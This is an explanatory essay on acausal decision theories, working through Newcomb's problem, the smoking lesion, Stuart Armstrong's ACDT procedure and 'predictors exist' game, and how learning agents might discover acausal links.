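# ACDT and other acausal decision theories: how they work and whether they are principled or ad hoc

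## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and the two standard theories

ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", is a rule for choosing among options that Stuart Armstrong proposed in January 2020. Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to act. Most decision theorists work with expected utility. They value an option by listing the outcomes that might follow if the agent took it, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, and adding the results. A rational agent takes the option with the highest total. The "if" in this method can be interpreted in different ways. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken them. The two rankings agree for most everyday choices, because an act that is a sign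 of a good result usually also helps to produce it. They can differ when another party can predict what the agent will do, and Armstrong had such cases in mind.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case comes from the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he wrote about it first in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, which set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

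In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor, often called Omega, forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in box B if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor's forecasts in similar cases have been right 99% of the time. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does will change what is in the boxes. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

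| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. But the agent also has excellent reason to expect $1,000,000 after one-boxing (the top left cell) and only $1,000 after two-boxing (the bottom right cell). Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer is right. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

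### Causal graphs, observing and setting

A causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, helps show exactly where the two theories diverge. Its nodes are variables, which can each take more than one value. An arrow between two nodes means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The graph comes with probabilities, which give the chance of each value of a node given the values of the nodes that point into it. The technique goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*). Judea Pearl's treatment is among the most influential modern ones.

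A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also tends to bring a storm, so a causal graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. No arrow joins the needle and the storm, but they are correlated because they share a cause. Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days, that the needle is always accurate, and that a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low needle should put the chance of a storm at 80%. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather, so they should keep the chance at its overall average, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.

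In Pearl's notation, Pr(storm | needle low) is the probability after observing the needle, and Pr(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability after setting it. The do-operator has a simple recipe. Delete every arrow into the node in question, give the node its value by hand, and leave all the other arrows and probabilities alone. In the barometer graph the probability of any combination of events is the product

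Pr(pressure) × Pr(needle | pressure) × Pr(storm | pressure),

and setting the needle removes the middle factor, since pressure no longer has any say in where the needle points. Deleting the incoming arrows in this way is "cutting".

Newcomb's problem has much the same structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) includes a graph of it with four nodes: the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, the prediction, the choice and the payoff. The predisposition is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, so an arrow runs from it to each. It affects the prediction because the predictor based her forecast on what the agent was like. The prediction and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow connects the prediction and the choice, but anyone who learns the choice can infer the predisposition behind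 it, and from that what the predictor probably did.

Cutting the arrows into the choice removes only one, the arrow from the predisposition. The predisposition still influences the prediction, and the prediction still determines what is in box B, but the choice now affects only whether the agent gets the $1,000 in box A. The choice no longer carries any information about the predictor.

### The two calculations

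An evidential decision theorist leaves the graph whole and treats each option as something observed. In symbols, the value of an option d is E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that the decision D turns out to be d. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time the sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin, and it would still win if the predictor were much less accurate than 99%. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses 95%, which gives expected payoffs of £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing ranks higher evidentially whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

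A causal decision theorist cuts first and then computes E[U | do(D = d)]. Call p the probability that box B is full. Since the choice has no influence on the contents, p has to be the same number in both lines:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. An agent who is confident that the predictor expected one-boxing, with p at 0.99, compares $990,000 for one box with $991,000 for two. An agent who expects to take both boxes, and so sets p at 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000. Self-knowledge may raise or lower p, but it changes both expected values by the same amount, so the advice is still to take both boxes.

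Theorists had stated CDT in other ways before they stated it with graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of statements of the form "if the agent were to do this, that would happen", while David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed the reading in terms of interventions in 1994, and Hitchcock (2016) extended it to odder cases with crystal balls and time travellers. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for this reading and thinks that fixing them leads more or less back to the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. All of these formulations lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

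MacDermott and colleagues point out that the evidential figures can be measured by observation alone, by recording what similar agents chose and what they got. The causal figures require a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns agents to take one box or two and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. By making the cut, CDT therefore values a choice as if it came from outside the situation, in a way the predictor had not modelled. In effect, the two sides disagree about whether an agent should reason this way when it is about to make the very choice that the predictor did model.

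Defenders of two-boxing imagine a friend who can see into box B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether B is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance and, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the argument, ought to follow the advice even if no such friend exists. One-boxers reply that nearly all of them leave with a million dollars, while nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them better options. They could choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and they took the smaller sum. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but not because they bought the more expensive ticket.

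On this view the problem simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor in their version responds only to what the agent will decide, not to how the agent decides, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Causal theorists can accept part of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her forecast, even though the act of one-boxing is itself irrational. This position is consistent, but it means the agent will wish beforehand to be someone who will later choose irrationally.

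### The smoking lesion

Agents who follow EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem, but the usual case against the theory is the smoking lesion, due to Skyrms. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist notices that smokers mostly have the lesion and abstains. If all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do, the expected values are the same as for the boxes, $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining. Yet abstaining protects nobody, because the agent already has the lesion or lacks it. The abstainer gives up a pleasure only to avoid a piece of bad news. A correlation that comes wholly from a common cause is no reason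 to abstain, so a causal decision theorist, who cuts the arrow from the lesion to the smoking, smokes. Many philosophers reject EDT because of cases like this one.

Defenders of EDT can reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Smoking and cancer are then uncorrelated from her point of view, so EDT permits smoking too. The defence does not cover agents who do not know their own desires or do not act on them. It is also unwelcome to anyone who liked EDT because it favours one-boxing. An agent who knows the common cause of her choice and the prediction learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes.

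The two graphs have almost the same shape. In both, a background condition influences the agent's act and, separately, a large prize, while the act controls only a small one. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must therefore either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke. But even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently when offered a binding commitment in advance. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast, because doing so raises her chance of the million, but she would refuse to bind herself to abstaining, because that doesn't improve her chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the difference to the predictor, who, unlike the lesion, builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do.

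### What "acausal" means

Because of this difference, theories that recommend both one-boxing and smoking treat the prediction, but not the lesion, as depending on the choice, although the choice physically influences neither. The mutual dependence between choice and prediction is called "acausal" because the later event has no physical influence on the earlier one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads 7336 on one knows what the other displays, barring a fault, even though no signal has passed between them. An accurate model of the agent is related to the agent in roughly the same way.

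The order of events doesn't matter much either. Suppose two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs match those of the two boxes, with the other person's choice in place of the prediction, but the choices may be simultaneous. A causal decision theorist defects, since neither person can affect the other. She sees only a correlation due to a common cause, like the one she rightly ignored when she chose to smoke. Her opponents think that in deciding what to do, she also settles what the other person does, and that an adequate theory has to take this into account.

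The theories meant to do so differ in how they represent the dependence. ACDT keeps the causal method but lets the agent add acausal links, which are arrows from its choice to things the choice does not physically cause, and learn from experience which links to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Wei Dai put forward updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent considers policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation, and follows the one that looks best before any observation is taken into account.

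## How ACDT works and the failure it was built to repair

Armstrong published ACDT on 15 January 2020. A day earlier he had described a game called "predictors exist" that he thought a follower of CDT could only lose. He wanted an example in which CDT's mistake would be harder to deny than in Newcomb's problem, where many people see nothing wrong with two-boxing. ACDT is easiest to understand as a repair for CDT's failure in this game.

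### The "predictors exist" game

A player faces a predictor and can say "zero", "one" or "leave". Saying "leave" ends the game, with nothing won or lost. If the player says "zero" or "one" and the predictor did not forecast that word, the player gains 3 units of utility and the game ends. If the predictor did forecast it, the player loses 1 unit and faces the same three options again. The predictor has a good model of the player and almost always forecasts the right word, so a player who notices this should leave.

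A CDT agent reasons differently. She gives some probability p to the predictor's having forecast "zero". Her choice has no influence on the forecast, so she uses the same p for every option, just as she used a single probability for the contents of box B. Counting one round at a time, her options are worth:

- "one": 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
- "zero": 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p
- "leave": 0

The first two values always add up to 2, so they can't both be below 1. If p is 0.5, each word is worth exactly 1. If she is 90% sure that the forecast was "zero", she says "one" and expects 2.6. So playing looks better to her than leaving, whatever she believes about the forecast.

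Then she loses, and playing again looks just as good. Suppose she has said "one" five times and the predictor has matched her each time. She may conclude that the predictor favours "one" and switch to "zero", but the predictor foresees the switch too. Her losses can raise or lower p, but no value of p makes leaving the best option. She would need to learn that the forecast varies with what she says, and her causal graph has no arrow linking the two. She can still believe that the predictor forecasts other players perfectly. The problem remains even if the forecast comes after she has spoken, which Armstrong allows as long as her word has no causal influence on it.

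An observer can work out what this habit costs. Let a be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose the player carries on until she wins. With probability 1 − a she wins 3 units at once. With probability a she loses 1 unit and is back where she started. The value V of playing until a win therefore satisfies

V = 3(1 − a) + a(V − 1),

which gives V = 3 − a/(1 − a). The fraction is the average number of matches before the first mismatch, and each match costs 1 unit.

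| Predictor's accuracy | Average number of matches before a win | Value of playing until a win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 |
| 99% | 99 | −96 |

Against a predictor who only guesses, playing is a good bet. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the player has about a 3% chance of finishing ahead, because she has to win within the first three rounds. Against a perfect predictor she never wins, and her losses have no limit.

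### Does CDT have to lose?

Two-boxers say they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gave them worse options. They can't say this about Armstrong's game, because every player can leave with 0 and the CDT agent turns that option down in every round. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues from a very similar case. In its "Adversarial Offer", a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, a seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, it has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses $0.25 on average.

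He also knows that at least one of the boxes is full. The probabilities he assigns to each box being full must add up to at least 1, so he gives at least one box a 50% or higher chance. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who hands out money for no obvious reason, this seller makes a profit, so someone would have a motive to set the case up.

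The seller does not need to predict people very accurately, because adjusting the prize makes any accuracy above 50% profitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee would help the player more than relying on being hard to predict. In Armstrong's game, it brings the predictor's accuracy down to 50%, and playing until a win is then worth 2. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to saying the better word, so CDT does not require her to toss it.

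A more serious objection, from Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, is that the buyer in this argument relies on the probabilities he held before he started to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected utility by the agent's beliefs when she chooses, including her beliefs about what she is about to do. In Armstrong's game, a player about to say "zero" or "one" would then expect that word to be forecast and would rather say the other. Leaving is unstable too, since a player about to leave still thinks that one of the words is worth at least 1.

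Schwarz recommends staying undecided about the boxes, which is profitable on average if the predictor cannot foresee how the indecision will end. If the predictor can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitively better in that case to buy nothing than to buy a box, but he can also see why someone might hold that no option is either permitted or forbidden. His version of CDT does not recommend playing Armstrong's game, but it doesn't clearly recommend leaving either.

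The claim that the player loses forever also depends on how she views her own future. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage on Monday at which the buyer can pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. A CDT buyer pays, because on Monday he views Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25 on it. Armstrong's player could view her later rounds the same way. If she expects to keep playing against a 99% predictor, another round is worth −96 to her, and she should leave now unless she is more than 97% sure of a mismatch. If she expects to leave next time, she risks only 1 unit by playing now, so she plays. A far-sighted CDT agent therefore has trouble settling on a plan, but it isn't obvious that she loses forever. Armstrong's player loses forever because she never sees herself as predictable, in this round or any later one.

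Another repair keeps two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent might use several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected value. In Armstrong's game, each word is worth −1 if the predictor is certain to have forecast it, so an agent whose distributions include both possibilities leaves. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. Armstrong's change, by contrast, also alters the answer to Newcomb's problem. The game is a good reason to change CDT, but it doesn't settle which change to make.

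### The procedure

The CDT player could not learn that the forecast varies with her choice because her graph had no arrow between them. Armstrong (2020), in *ACDT*, gives the agent a way to add one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the causal graph of the situation, as CDT would.
2. Cut the arrows into the choice. The agent keeps any information it has gained from them, such as what it knows about its own predisposition.
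3. Add a possible link from the choice to every other node.
4. Judge which of the resulting graphs fits the world.
5. Choose as CDT would in that graph.

Only steps 3 and 4 are new. In the four-node graph of Newcomb's problem, the choice already points to the payoff, so step 3 can add two more links, one to the prediction and one to the predisposition. Each may be present or absent, so there are four graphs to compare. Armstrong discusses only two, the one with no added link and the one with a link to the prediction. In general, n possible links give 2ⁿ graphs, which are soon too many to compare unless the agent can ignore most of them.

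The agent must cut the arrows into its choice before it adds the new links. The original graph has an arrow from the predisposition to the choice, so adding a link from the choice to the predisposition would create a loop, which causal graphs do not permit. After the cut, no arrow leads into the choice, so no path from the choice can return to it, however many links the agent adds.

Equations make the effect of a link more precise. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes a causal graph as a set of equations, one for each node. Each variable is a function of the nodes that point to it and of an error term, which covers every other influence. The prediction then has one of two equations, the first without the link and the second with it:

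- prediction := f(predisposition, error)
- prediction := g(predisposition, choice, error)

The agent sets the choice by deleting the choice's own equation and putting the chosen value into every other equation that contains the choice. The first equation doesn't contain the choice, so the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. In the second, the chosen value affects the prediction and therefore what is in box B.

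Sjölander also separates the agent's subjective model from its actual situation. On this definition, a CDT agent picks the act with the highest expected utility when she sets it in her own model. An ACDT agent with a linked graph follows the same rule, but its model contains an arrow that a causal theorist would not accept.

### What the links stand for

In Sjölander's framework every equation describes a causal relationship, but Armstrong doesn't claim this about the links he adds. A link might run backwards in time, or it might be shorthand for something more complicated, such as a predictor who has studied the agent. The agent doesn't need to know which, because step 5 uses only the probabilities. Suppose that box B is full 99% of the time when the agent takes one box and 1% of the time when it takes both. The linked graph contains the same probabilities whether the predictor scanned the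 agent's brain, ran a copy of it, or received a message from the future, so the agent takes one box in each case.

The same treatment works for choices that two agents make at the same moment. When an ACDT agent plays against an exact copy of itself and each can cooperate or defect, it can link its choice to the copy's and cooperate. According to Armstrong, the agent cannot formalise the statement that the two are identical, and only notices that they always do the same thing.

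This neutrality makes ACDT simple to state, and it lets an agent use a correlation that it cannot explain. But an agent that doesn't know why a link holds has little reason to expect the same link in an unfamiliar situation. It has to learn from experience which links to keep, and until then it may act no better than a CDT agent.

### A reconstruction in numbers

Armstrong gives no formulas. His description also leaves open what the agent should do while it is still unsure which graph fits. The following is a reconstruction and not his own statement. Give each graph G a probability w(G), with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and value an option d by averaging over the graphs:

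value of d = Σ w(G) × E_G[U | do(D = d)]

The second factor is the ordinary CDT value of d in graph G. The formula has much the same form as Lewis's version of CDT, except that some of the hypotheses it averages over include acausal links. A strict causal theorist gives those hypotheses zero probability, and the formula then reduces to CDT.

For Newcomb's problem two graphs are enough. Let q be the probability of the graph with a link from the choice to the prediction, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time in that graph. In the graph without the link, box B is full with probability p whatever the agent does. The options are worth:

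- one box: q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: q × $11,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes p and leaves q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000. This difference is positive whenever q is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. So an agent that is 99.8% sure its choice has no link to the prediction should still take one box.

The threshold is so low because of the prizes. If box B may hold M, box A holds k and the predictor's accuracy is a, one-boxing wins when

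q > k / ((2a − 1) × M).

With the usual prizes, a predictor who is right only 60% of the time raises the threshold to 0.5%. If the predictor were right 50.05% of the time, which is EDT's break-even point, the agent would have to be certain of the link just to be indifferent. If the large prize were only $2,000, the threshold for a 99% predictor would be 51%.

Armstrong describes the agent as working out which graph is correct and then maximising utility. That description fits another reading at least as well, in which the agent commits to the single most probable graph. Such an agent would one-box only once the linked graph became more probable than the other, so with q at 5% it would take both boxes. Averaging is closer to how expected utility handles uncertainty elsewhere, because it accounts for how much the agent stands to lose if it is wrong.

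Averaging also lets improbable links change the agent's decision. The smoking lesion has the same payoffs as the boxes, so the arithmetic is the same. An agent that gives more than a 1 in 980 chance to a link from smoking to the lesion will make EDT's mistake and abstain. The averaging version of ACDT therefore needs strong evidence against bad links as well as some evidence for good ones.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it would be just as convenient to be uncertain about the right decision theory, and found it easier to imagine changing one's mind about decision theory than about causal structure. In Newcomb's problem the two kinds of uncertainty can lead to the same calculation, because the linked graph gives the same values as EDT, so q could equally stand for the agent's confidence in EDT. But they respond to evidence differently. An agent that faces the boxes many times can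 observe whether their contents vary with its choice. A causal theorist can accept all of those observations and still hold that two-boxing is rational, so the observations alone needn't change anyone's mind about decision theory.

### Links only to the choice's former parents

Step 3 lets the agent link its choice to any node in the graph, even one with no plausible relation to the choice. Armstrong also describes a narrower version in which the agent may add links only from the choice to its former parents, reversing the arrows it cut in step 2. In the four-node graph of Newcomb's problem, the only such parent is the predisposition. A link from the choice to the predisposition is enough to produce one-boxing, since an arrow already runs from the predisposition to the prediction.

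The narrower version leaves fewer graphs to compare and rules out some mistakes in advance. In Armstrong's example, a predictor sends the agent a letter about possible termites in her house. The termites are not a parent of her choice, so she never considers that her decision could affect whether they are there.

Armstrong nevertheless preferred to allow links to any node. In the termite case, one of the choice's parents is the agent's decision algorithm. This is a logical node, which stands for the result of a computation, and Armstrong notes that it might not exist in physical reality. An agent whose graph contained only physical events might therefore leave it out. If the choice then had no parent that led to the prediction, the narrower version would have no useful arrow to reverse, and the agent would two-box. Allowing links to any node lets the agent consider more models of the world,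 including models in which it has not identified what connects its choice to the prediction.

In any case, the restriction would not keep out every bad link. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is a parent of the choice to smoke, so the narrower version permits a link from smoking to the lesion, which a smoker ought to reject. Similarly, air pressure is a parent of the barometer needle's position, so someone who pushed the needle down and applied the same rule would have to consider whether the push had lowered the pressure. The agent has far fewer links to consider but still has to judge which of them are real.

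### When an ACDT agent leaves the game

In each round of Armstrong's game, the choice and the prediction together determine the payoff and whether there will be another round. The ACDT agent also considers a graph with a link from its choice to the prediction. In that graph, choosing either word is worth 3(1 − a) − a = 3 − 4a, where a is the predictor's accuracy. This is −0.96 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Leaving is worth 0, so an agent who is sure of the link leaves at once.

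An agent who is unsure can use the reconstruction. Suppose that in the graph without the link the predictor is equally likely to have forecast either word, so that a round is worth 1. If q is the probability of the linked graph, the average value of a round is

q × (3 − 4a) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q × (4a − 2).

The agent leaves when this falls below zero, which happens when q is above 1/(4a − 2). For a 99% predictor the threshold is 51%, so it hardly matters here whether the agent averages over graphs or picks the most probable one. If the predictor is right 75% of the time or less, the agent never has a reason to leave, since playing then at least breaks even (see the table above).

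The chance to leave later does not change the threshold. The agent reaches another round only after a match, and a match makes the linked graph more probable. So if this round is not worth playing, the next one won't be either.

How long the agent keeps playing depends on the probability it initially gives the link. A match has a probability of 99% in the linked graph and 50% in the other, so each match roughly doubles the odds in favour of the link. An agent that starts at 1% leaves after seven matches, having lost 7 units. One that starts at one in a million leaves after 21. Armstrong expects the agent to need only a few rounds, which is about right unless it starts out extremely sceptical. An agent that starts at exactly zero stays there however often it loses, so it keeps playing like the CDT agent in the original game.

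## How an agent learns which acausal links to keep

The agent that left Armstrong's game after seven matches already knew how likely a match was with and without the link, so it only had to count matches. In an unfamiliar problem, an agent would have to learn those probabilities along with the graph. In *ACDT*, Armstrong expects an agent that has tried one-boxing and two-boxing a few times to know that the graph with the link gives more accurate predictions, but he offers no rule for comparing the graphs. The comparison matters because, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing presuppose different Bayes nets (graphs with probabilities attached), so an agent that chooses a graph has more or less chosen an answer.

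### Scoring two graphs

The agent can compare the two graphs using a standard Bayesian method. For each graph, it calculates how probable its observations were, averaging over the possible values of the unknown rates. It then multiplies its prior odds between the graphs by the ratio of these two probabilities.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph without a link has one unknown rate, the chance r that box B is full. The linked graph has two, r₁ after one-boxing and r₂ after two-boxing. Suppose that the agent begins with uniform priors, which treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It takes one box five times and both boxes five times, and the predictor is right every time. The probabilities of these ten results are:

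- no link: ∫ r⁵(1 − r)⁵ dr = (5! × 5!)/11! = 1/2772
- link: ∫ r₁⁵ dr₁ × ∫ (1 − r₂)⁵ dr₂ = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36

The results are 77 times as probable with the link as without it. An agent that started at even odds is now almost 99% sure of the link. If the predictor had made one mistake in each set of five, the ratio would have been only about 3 to 1.

Now suppose the agent takes both boxes ten times and finds box B empty each time, again as the predictor forecast. Both graphs give this result a probability of 1/11, so the agent learns nothing about the link. Although the predictor has been right every time, the agent has never seen what happens when it one-boxes. If it then one-boxed once and found the box full, the linked graph would become six times as probable as the other.

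Whether the agent ever plays that round depends on how it handles its uncertainty. If it acts on the most probable graph and breaks ties in favour of CDT's graph, it may keep taking both boxes forever. An agent that averages over the graphs will try one-boxing. After ten empty boxes, it puts the chance of a full box at 1/12 if it takes both again. In the linked graph it knows nothing about r₁, so it puts the chance of a full box after one-boxing at 1/2. If the two graphs are equally likely, one-boxing is then worth about $207,000 more. Such an agent would in fact take both boxes only in the first round. It needs no separate instruction to experiment, because its average already includes the chance that an untried option pays well.

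Evidence against a link builds up much more slowly. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds, 50 of each kind, and box B is full in exactly half of each. The graph without a link is then only about four times as probable as the linked graph, because the linked graph fits the same results when r₁ and r₂ are equal. If the rates are equal, the agent takes both boxes under either graph. But with the usual prizes, a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh the $1,000 in box A, and it would take millions of rounds to rule out a difference that small.

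### A coin that hides the link

The agent must therefore vary its choices. Programs that learn by trial and error often do this by letting a random number pick the action in a small share of rounds. The method fails here if the predictor knows the agent's general habits but cannot foresee the random number.

Suppose the agent one-boxes in nine of ten rounds, then two-boxes in nine of another ten. The random number causes the one exception in each set, and the predictor forecasts that set's usual choice every time.

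| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of mostly one-boxing | 9 rounds, box B full | 1 round, box B full |
| Ten rounds of mostly two-boxing | 1 round, box B empty | 9 rounds, box B empty |

Within each row, the contents of box B never varied with the choice, and taking both boxes paid $1,000 more. If the agent scores each row separately, the evidence favours the graph without a link by 3.3 to 1. If it pools all twenty rounds, box B was full in nine of the ten one-boxing rounds and one of the ten two-boxing rounds, which favours the link by about 320 to 1. The agent's conclusion therefore depends on whether it tracks its own habits. An agent that does, and that regards its present habit as settled when it chooses, will learn to take both boxes. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round has no habit to track, and its combined data show no link either.

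*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar case. A logical inductor is an algorithm that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own behaviour. An agent built on one plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they give it a better result and it learns to defect. The opponent then comes to expect defection, but the agent still treats this expectation as independent of what it does.

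### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In the usual models of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the situation and the agent's action. The paper lets the reward also depend directly on the agent's policy, which may give each action a probability. In one of its examples, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may have fewer accidents and lose little time. If other drivers know that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, and the same careful driving then earns less reward.

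Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes, 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the other. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, whichever action the agent happens to draw. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10x
- both boxes: 10x + 5
- the policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But for any given x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

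Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate of the reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing fails this test because an agent with that policy gets 10 but would get 15 by taking both boxes. Always two-boxing passes because the agent gets 5 and would get nothing by taking one box. A mixture of the two fails because the agent sometimes takes one box when taking both would get it 5 more.

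Their main theorem concerns a learner that eventually chooses the actions it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Such a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other, it would eventually estimate that a different action was better and change its policy. It therefore cannot settle on one-boxing in this version of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing earns twice as much.

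The learner has to keep exploring so that the estimates are accurate even for actions it rarely takes. If it doesn't, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it continues to take do equally well. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this weaker condition, so a learner could settle on one-boxing if it stopped exploring before it discovered that taking both boxes would pay more.

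Learners also don't always settle on a policy. A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards change continuously with the policy, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which a large class of learners almost surely never reaches one. They also ran experiments on a version of Death in Damascus, in which Death forecasts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits for it there. The best policy in their version, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and otherwise stay in Damascus. Over thousands of runs, the learners reliably found this policy as long as their random experimentation decreased slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does, the learners kept changing which move they favoured. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners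 never settle in this game, but have not proved it.

The theorem does not apply directly to ACDT, because ACDT compares graphs and doesn't keep a separate reward estimate for each action. But an ACDT agent would still have to learn from the same kind of data, in which exploratory two-boxing always pays more.

### Exploring where the predictor can see

The trap depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary model of reinforcement learning covers that case, and the agent can discover the link by trying both actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes experiments in which unmodified learning programs learned the action with the highest expected utility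 in a version of the problem. This need not conflict with the theorem, which concerns predictors who forecast the policy. Bell and colleagues think that version is more realistic for AI systems, since someone who has a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without knowing which action it will select.

An agent could instead experiment with whole policies, for example by one-boxing for a month and two-boxing for the next. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to policies and converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. In the table above, the box was full in all ten rounds under one policy and in none under the other, which favours a link from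 policy to prediction by about 32,000 to 1.

A causal theorist could accept this link without changing her theory, because the policy came before the forecast and causally influenced it. She would adopt the one-boxing policy beforehand and still take both boxes when she chooses. An agent can learn which policy to adopt by experimenting with policies. But ACDT one-boxes only if the agent's choice is still linked to the forecast once the policy is fixed, and these experiments do not show that it is.

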